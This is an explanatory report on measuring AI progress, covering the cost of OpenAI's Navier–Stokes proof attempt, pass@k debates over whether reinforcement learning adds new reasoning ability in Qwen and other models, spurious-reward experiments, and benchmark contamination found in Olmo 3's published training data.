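The result is less informative about how much of the ability came from the model. OpenAI used an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, gave it an enormous amount of inference compute, and reported the result at only that level of compute. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same amount of compute and the internal model much less. METR notes that for an earlier result, on the Erdős unit-distance problem, OpenAI did report how the probability of a solution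 changed with inference compute.

According to Axios, OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and credit is disputed. This also complicates matters, because even a rumour can help by suggesting that a problem is within reach.

According to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution after about 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion output tokens, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. The total was about 300 billion tokens, including the other problems OpenAI attempted. Willison estimates that the full 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives said only that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, and the internal model's actual cost is unknown.

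Greenblatt's measure is hard to apply here because nobody knows what it would have cost people to find this proof. Counting only the successful attempt would also be misleading. If a $6.5 million effort succeeds half the time, the expected cost of a solution is $13 million. OpenAI has not said how often its agents would succeed if it ran them again.

Spending on this scale works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A proof checker, for example, rejects failed proofs, so 9,999 failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. METR cites research in which repeated sampling kept producing more correct solutions as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, but common methods of picking the right one without an automatic checker stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A company that asked 10,000 agents for a business plan would have no such checker and would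 still have to choose among the plans.

Brown told The New York Times that the Navier–Stokes effort was a "very expensive process", but that the costs of running AI tend to fall. If they fell by the same factor as in the 20 months after GPT-3.5, $6.5 million would become about $24,000. But the research METR cites also finds that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so the first users of each new ability will probably still pay a lot for it.

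## Reinforcement learning on Qwen's mathematics models: new ability or better use of old

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort made a very large number of attempts and used a program that could check whether one was correct. Researchers use the same method on small open models to study what reinforcement learning adds. They give the base model hundreds of tries per problem and compare the problems it solves with those the trained model solves. If the base model solves all the problems the trained model does, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. The trained model has gained a new ability if it solves problems that the base model practically never does.

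Many of these experiments start from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, or from its mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math. This choice turned out to be risky because Qwen2.5-Math could recite questions from a popular test, and its score on that test rose by more than 20 points even when researchers rewarded its answers at random.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sampled a larger number n, counted the correct answers c, and computed

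pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A simpler method, computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the 20% success rate, gives 67%.

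The simpler method's estimates are too low on average. For example, a model that is right half the time has a true pass@2 of 75%. If it is sampled twice, it gets neither answer right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

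Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. One of the programming models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used unit tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they chose the one the model gave the highest average log-probability.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Most of the studies below use a training algorithm called GRPO. For each problem it samples a group of answers, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes an advantage:

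A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal.

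If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Updates from easier problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

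| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k (%) | Trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 8 | 55 | 50 |
| 256 | nearly 100 | 50 |

If training had left the second problem at 2%, both models would have scored nearly 100 with 256 attempts. Pass@1 would have risen by 30 points without any change in the set of problems the model can solve.

### Base models overtake trained ones

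*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics tests, and made similar comparisons on programming and problems with images. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

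Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 on held-out problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore happened while the model was overfitting to a small set of problems, and a larger training set might have prevented it.

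The trained model also solved few problems that the base model did not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not. Six training algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on written answers from R1, a stronger model, scored clearly above its base model at every k tested.

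Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. They didn't claim this would always be true, and suggested better exploration, larger training runs and tasks with several rounds of interaction as ways past the limit.

Even if they are right about how far such training can go, the gain in pass@1 is real. A user who asks once gets a correct answer to 28% of the held-out problems instead of 10%, without needing 256 attempts or a way to check them.

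### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would guess the right answer to 64% of problems within 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that much of base models' success at large k comes from flawed solutions that happen to end in the right number.

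Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which gives credit only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek graded each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

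The advantage did not extend to every test. The base model also soon found valid solutions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AMC23, which comes from an easier competition. The trained model did not improve on Minerva, probably because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the chance that the model reasons correctly, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average advantage of a correctly reasoned solution is

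(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, correct reasoning gets about +1.46 on average and flawed reasoning about −0.36. But the argument needs the model to reason correctly at least some of the time, so it fits the view that training strengthens what is already there.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' success, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some solutions themselves. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that were easy to guess, then checked the hardest of the remaining ones that the base model had solved. For five of six, at least one solution was valid, and a seventh case was unclear. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. The automatic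 grader, which Wen and colleagues admit makes mistakes, may also favour the tidy style of reasoning models. As evidence for the other side, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead over the base model on LiveCodeBench even at large k.

### Longer training and more varied tasks

Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer and on several kinds of task. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes the ProRL result as a sustained gain in pass@k. *AuXSpec* (2026) says that prolonged training reportedly expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

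Several experiments from 2026 support the idea that training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *AuXSpec* trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the trained model solved 96.3% and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model still solved more than the starting model did with 256.

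*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled setting with five levels of difficulty. At the hardest levels, the base model couldn't practically reach full solutions even with 1,024 attempts, while the trained model found them reliably within 16. *PRISM* (2026) trained IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, which began to solve coding problems on which its pass rate had been zero.

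Other work from the same year supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen2.5-Math model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. The paper still attributes a modest gain in reasoning to longer training, in addition to a much larger gain from better formatting.

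*Steepest Paths First* found that the untrained model came close to the trained one at large k when both used the same prompt format and token budget. Training still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, made answers 25% shorter, and cut the share that ran out of tokens from 9.6% to 1.6%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both sides can be partly right. It tracked individual problems while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

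Some of that movement must be chance, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time. The paper's second experiment is stronger evidence. After the model was trained only on problems it had initially failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

The dispute also depends on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simple steps until the model can chain them together. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, because although the base model could do each step, it was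 very unlikely to solve the whole problem in as many attempts as a user would pay for.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by changing only a small share of the tokens in its answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems before and after training, which raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

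With 256 attempts, the mixed system also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5% against 61.4%), because it kept more of the base model's variety. That supports the view that most of the skill was already in the base model. The gain from training is still not trivial, because the trained model had to supply the crucial tokens, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. The improved answers were also about twice as long as the base model's, so some of the gain came with more inference compute per question.

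### Random rewards that raised scores

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason, a model rewarded at random should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They changed only the rule for rewards and kept the training problems and other settings the same.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
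|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The researchers chose the wrong answers by taking the model's most common answer to each training problem and keeping only the problems where that answer was wrong. These answers are often nearly correct, so rewarding them can still favour mostly sound reasoning, whereas a coin toss carries no information about the answer.

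Sham rewards almost always failed outside the Qwen family. Versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 gained little or got worse, although OLMo 2 improved substantially with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which was written after the training cutoff of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage even on Qwen, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

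Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It got 61% of those answers right, against 28% of the answers without code. Training with sham rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Across the rewards, 58% of the model's average gain came from questions on which it switched from words to code.

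Much of the same benefit came without training. When the researchers made the model start with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no comparable skill to draw on. But code wasn't the whole explanation, since rewarding wrong answers still raised Qwen's MATH-500 score when answers containing Python earned no reward.

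Random rewards can reinforce what a model already tends to do because of clipping, a detail of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, so random updates are limited on both sides and roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, takes effect, so the already likely token becomes more likely on average. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, scores went up or down by chance.

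### Finishing questions the model had only partly seen

Random rewards could also have strengthened a habit of reciting memorized solutions. Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by giving models only the beginning of each question. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The prompt stopped before 2²⁴ appeared. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

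The table gives the percentage of questions whose endings each model reproduced exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

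Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Even a skilled solver can't work out a problem whose key number is missing, so this is strong evidence of contamination. The low figure for Minerva, which is older than Qwen2.5, shows that models don't always memorize public tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its own report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and validation problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

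The truncated-question test can also miss contamination, because a model may have memorized an answer or a reworded version of a question without being able to reproduce the original text.

This finding also affects the argument over pass@k, because Qwen's base models may solve some old problems at large k when one sample reproduces a memorised solution. That would make the base model look more capable than it is, and might hide new ability in the trained one. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama, which shows much less sign of memorisation, so contamination is unlikely to explain their whole result.

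### Arithmetic that nobody had published

To remove memory from the comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps and tested it on 300 more, then did the same with ten-step expressions. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. They gave partial credit instead:

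reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The researchers add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 scores about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Reversing the reward, so that better answers received less, quickly ruined the model's performance. After training with correct rewards, Qwen's average reward exceeded what the untrained model got by keeping the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues think it had learned to chain single steps it could already do well, much as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16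 score even with correct rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that sham rewards worked on MATH-500 because of contamination rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics. Contamination probably explains much of the result, but their experiment doesn't isolate it, because long decimal arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in kind as well as in being new. A habit that helps a model with one may not help with the other. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because its problems are new but of the same general kind as those in MATH-500, and sham rewards did little there too. With only 30 problems, though, that test can't rule out a small effect.

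Shao and colleagues also report evidence against pure recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but it stopped using code when they retold the same questions as different stories. Its skill therefore depended on familiar wording, even where it didn't depend on remembering the exact answer.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, which left the models nothing to recall. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the results of training with random rewards still differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. Evidently, a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce, even without a leaked question.

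*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and describes the question as unresolved. It cites work in which the clipping effect was too small to matter and random rewards also produced gains in other model families. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### Controls for a training experiment

Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who reports that a new training method adds 20 points on MATH-500 should also train a copy of the model with random rewards for comparison. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, out of a total gain of 29.1. This difference is only a rough measure of what the information in the reward contributed, because the two kinds of training can improve the model in different ways. With correct rewards, for example,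 Qwen's use of code first rose and later fell as its reasoning in words improved.

A comparison with sham rewards can't rule out memorisation. If a model has memorised a test, training with correct rewards may bring out those memories more effectively than training with random rewards, and the difference would look like learning. Testing on fresh tasks avoids this problem. Newly written competition problems are a better check than random arithmetic because they resemble the original test more closely.

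Tests need to include several model families because a method can work on Qwen models but not on others. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods, one that uses the model's own majority vote as the answer key and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often didn't improve others.

A fair comparison also requires a good prompt for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat format substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, so part of the apparent gain from training only made up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model that is given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training. By that standard, the baseline should include the 15 points that Qwen gained from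 one sentence about Python.

These controls take a lot of computing. Wen and colleagues needed 32 graphics processors for over two weeks to repeat one training run on a 32-billion-parameter model, and their copy scored about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with the original's reported score of over 50%. A sham-reward run would need about as much computing. Researchers with small budgets could run the controls on a smaller model, though Shao and colleagues found that random rewards helped smaller models less.

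### From small open models to frontier training

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this kind use models with at most 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning costs so much. The runs are also short. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems at every step, or about 460,000 answers in total. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, the run produced at most 3.8 billion tokens, while pretraining typically uses trillions. By contrast, xAI appears to have used as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

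Shao and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities "at the compute scales of open-source post-training pipelines". Frontier training is more likely to produce abilities the base model practically lacks, for two reasons. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so it gets a learning signal from more of them. A company with thousands of practice environments can also keep adding harder tasks as the model improves, and is less likely to run out of useful problems than a team training on a set of 2,000.

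Direct evidence on larger models is thin. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model with more than 100 billion parameters, to search for information and answer questions. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen. This is some evidence that training added new ability, but Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts, so sixteen is too few to settle the question.

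The continued rise from o1 to o3 also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes better use of old ability, because both sides expect more training to raise pass@1. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show what the base model could have found with as many attempts.

The warnings about contamination and weak baselines apply to other models better than the numbers do, because leaked questions and bad prompts can distort a comparison at any model size. Outsiders can't run Yue and colleagues' comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because those companies don't release their base models. DeepSeek has released both R1 and its base model, so a group with enough hardware could measure pass@k for both on new problems, with up to hundreds or thousands of attempts at each, and have experts read a sample of the solutions.

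## Test questions and their near-copies in training data: Olmo 3 and other open models

Wu and colleagues had to infer from Qwen2.5-Math's behaviour that it had trained on MATH-500 questions, because Alibaba keeps the training data private. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can search it directly for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for near-copies as well as exact copies. A near-copy is worded differently from a test question but can still teach a model to answer it. The researchers call the presence of near-copies in training data soft contamination.

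Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for shared strings of text. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching runs of 50 characters. This method catches pasted questions but misses rewritten ones, which are hard to avoid. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets.

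### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a near-copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps track of unfinished lists in a stack. A function in Olmo 3's training data does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs look different, but a programmer who understood one could easily write the other.

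The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared each passage v with each test question u using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the two coding benchmarks, the language model Gemini 3 Flash then checked up to 100 of the closest passages from each of five training datasets. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the passages it flagged.

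| Benchmark | Tasks | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Near-copies of every question |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Near-copies of 76% of questions |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of questions |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No copies |

This can happen without anyone copying MBPP, because a lot of ordinary code includes functions that flatten a list. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a near-copy. The researchers applied developers' published filters to the near-copies. The best single filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

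Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real matches. But even a low rate of false matches can greatly inflate the share of questions with at least one match. If the judge wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, checking 500 candidates per question would produce at least one false match for 39% of the questions that had no real one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). In a manual check of 190 pairs, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of those that were not near-copies, though the second judge should have caught many of these errors.

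Checking only the closest passage to each question avoids most of this problem. That passage was a near-copy for 90% of MBPP questions and 28% of CodeForces questions. The MBPP result is therefore reliable, but the true share of CodeForces questions with near-copies could be well below 76%.

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after learning from example answers, 28.4% after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies in the preference data. The copies can therefore explain at most 4.5 points of the 14.9-point rise, even though they covered half the test.

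### What the copies did to scores

To measure the effect of copies, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves and a related control benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. The MuSR near-copies in the table keep the logic of each mystery but tell a new story, the ZebraLogic ones are paraphrases, and the MBPP ones include new programs for the same tasks.

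| Training examples | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, near-copies | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, near-copies | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
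| MBPP, near-copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on mysteries it had seen and on mysteries it hadn't. It must have learned how to solve this type of mystery, because memorising particular cases would have helped only with the half it had seen. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model improved on new questions from the same benchmark but not on a related benchmark.

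The evidence that the gain is shallow is weaker than the evidence that it generalizes within MuSR. The control, True Detective, is another set of mysteries, and Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before training, when guessing gives about 24%. A test this hard could easily miss a modest improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic is a science test, which has little in common with logic puzzles.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Near-copies hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and a version with shuffled clues, different objects and paraphrased text lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points. Many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's original training data. Near-copies of MBPP questions raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, more than they added on MBPP's unseen half. Margins of error of several points make the exact comparison uncertain,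 but the gains look like ordinary learning about programming.

Training on passages about similar topics that were not near-copies produced no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP, and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Topical similarity alone therefore doesn't explain the improvements. The MuSR gains grew when a better model wrote the solutions, so the quality of the solutions matters too.

### A realistic dose

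Training a model only on copies of a test exaggerates what happens in practice, so the researchers estimated how common near-copies are in training data. For a typical MBPP question, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training passages were near-copies, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training passages.

They then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with near-copies of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than a copy trained only on ordinary examples. The gain was 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

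This dose is realistic for each question but may be too high overall. It is based on MBPP, whose simple tasks commonly have near-copies, while the search found none for MuSR. Because all 125 questions had copies, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries. Olmo 3 showed no advantage on unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of its later advantage came from the comparison model's drop from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing. They show that a small share of near-copies can add about 10 points, but not that Olmo 3's published MuSR score includes such a gain.

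Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their work to debunk language models. They say benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow)", not "illusory". On the project's web page, *soft contamination*, they attribute recent gains to both better models and a growing amount of training data that resembles the tests. They add that it would be unfair to think Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because the Olmo team had published its data.

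### Giving every model the same practice

When training on a collection of murder mysteries improves a model's performance on new ones, the training is a form of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training on the test task accounted for nearly all of newer models' lead over older ones at equal pretraining compute.

The researchers divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports from about that time began to describe pretraining on material that resembles tests. The pretraining data for Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions paired with answers, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data as questions and answers. To give every model the same preparation, the researchers fine-tuned each one before testing it, making three passes through the training data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks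 for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

Older models gained far more from this practice than newer ones, as we would expect if the newer ones had already practised. The newer models' remaining lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Newer models had also raised the best score available at each level of compute, but after equal practice this improvement was about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K.

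Practice also changed the ranking of model families. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had similar scores for the same amount of compute. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still closely matches Llama 2 with 70 billion, because Meta trained the smaller model on much more text. Pretraining the two models took similar amounts of compute, but the smaller one costs much less to use.

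When the researchers hid MMLU's answer options and measured which answer each model rated the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at multiple-choice exams but apparently had little more knowledge, which agrees with Li's finding that recall of rare facts has hardly improved at a fixed model size.

Practice can also make an ability seem to emerge with less pretraining. Without it, the older models' MMLU scores stayed near chance until pretraining reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so smaller models had already learned some of the material but couldn't answer questions about it in this format.

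Giving models equal practice requires access to their parameters and suitable training material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for separate material. It uses one sample from the benchmark for initial training, then applies reinforcement learning on the other questions. The mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA ranked models quite differently before this training and much more similarly after it. This agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, but we would expect two tests of similar skills to rank models similarly.

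### Inflation or legitimate teaching

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice on the test task to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. The researchers think banning language models from practising on the test task would be equally futile, and that testers should let every model practise.

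The Olympic comparison works well for ranking models but less well for measuring progress, because a medal rewards a particular race, while a benchmark score matters mainly as a guide to performance on other work. Whether practice counts as inflation depends on what readers take the score to mean. A rise on MMLU that comes from practice misleads anyone who reads it as new knowledge. MuSR is a harder case than GSM8K's word problems, because few people need help solving fictional murder mysteries, and the test is useful mainly as a sign of broader reasoning.

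Giving models equal practice before a test can also hide a real difference between them. Suppose a new model learned to solve word problems during pretraining, and an old model can learn to do so with a little fine-tuning. They will tie after practice, but before it only the new model could have helped a pupil with homework. Scores after practice are therefore more useful to a developer choosing a base model to train further, and scores before practice are more useful to someone who will use the model as it is.

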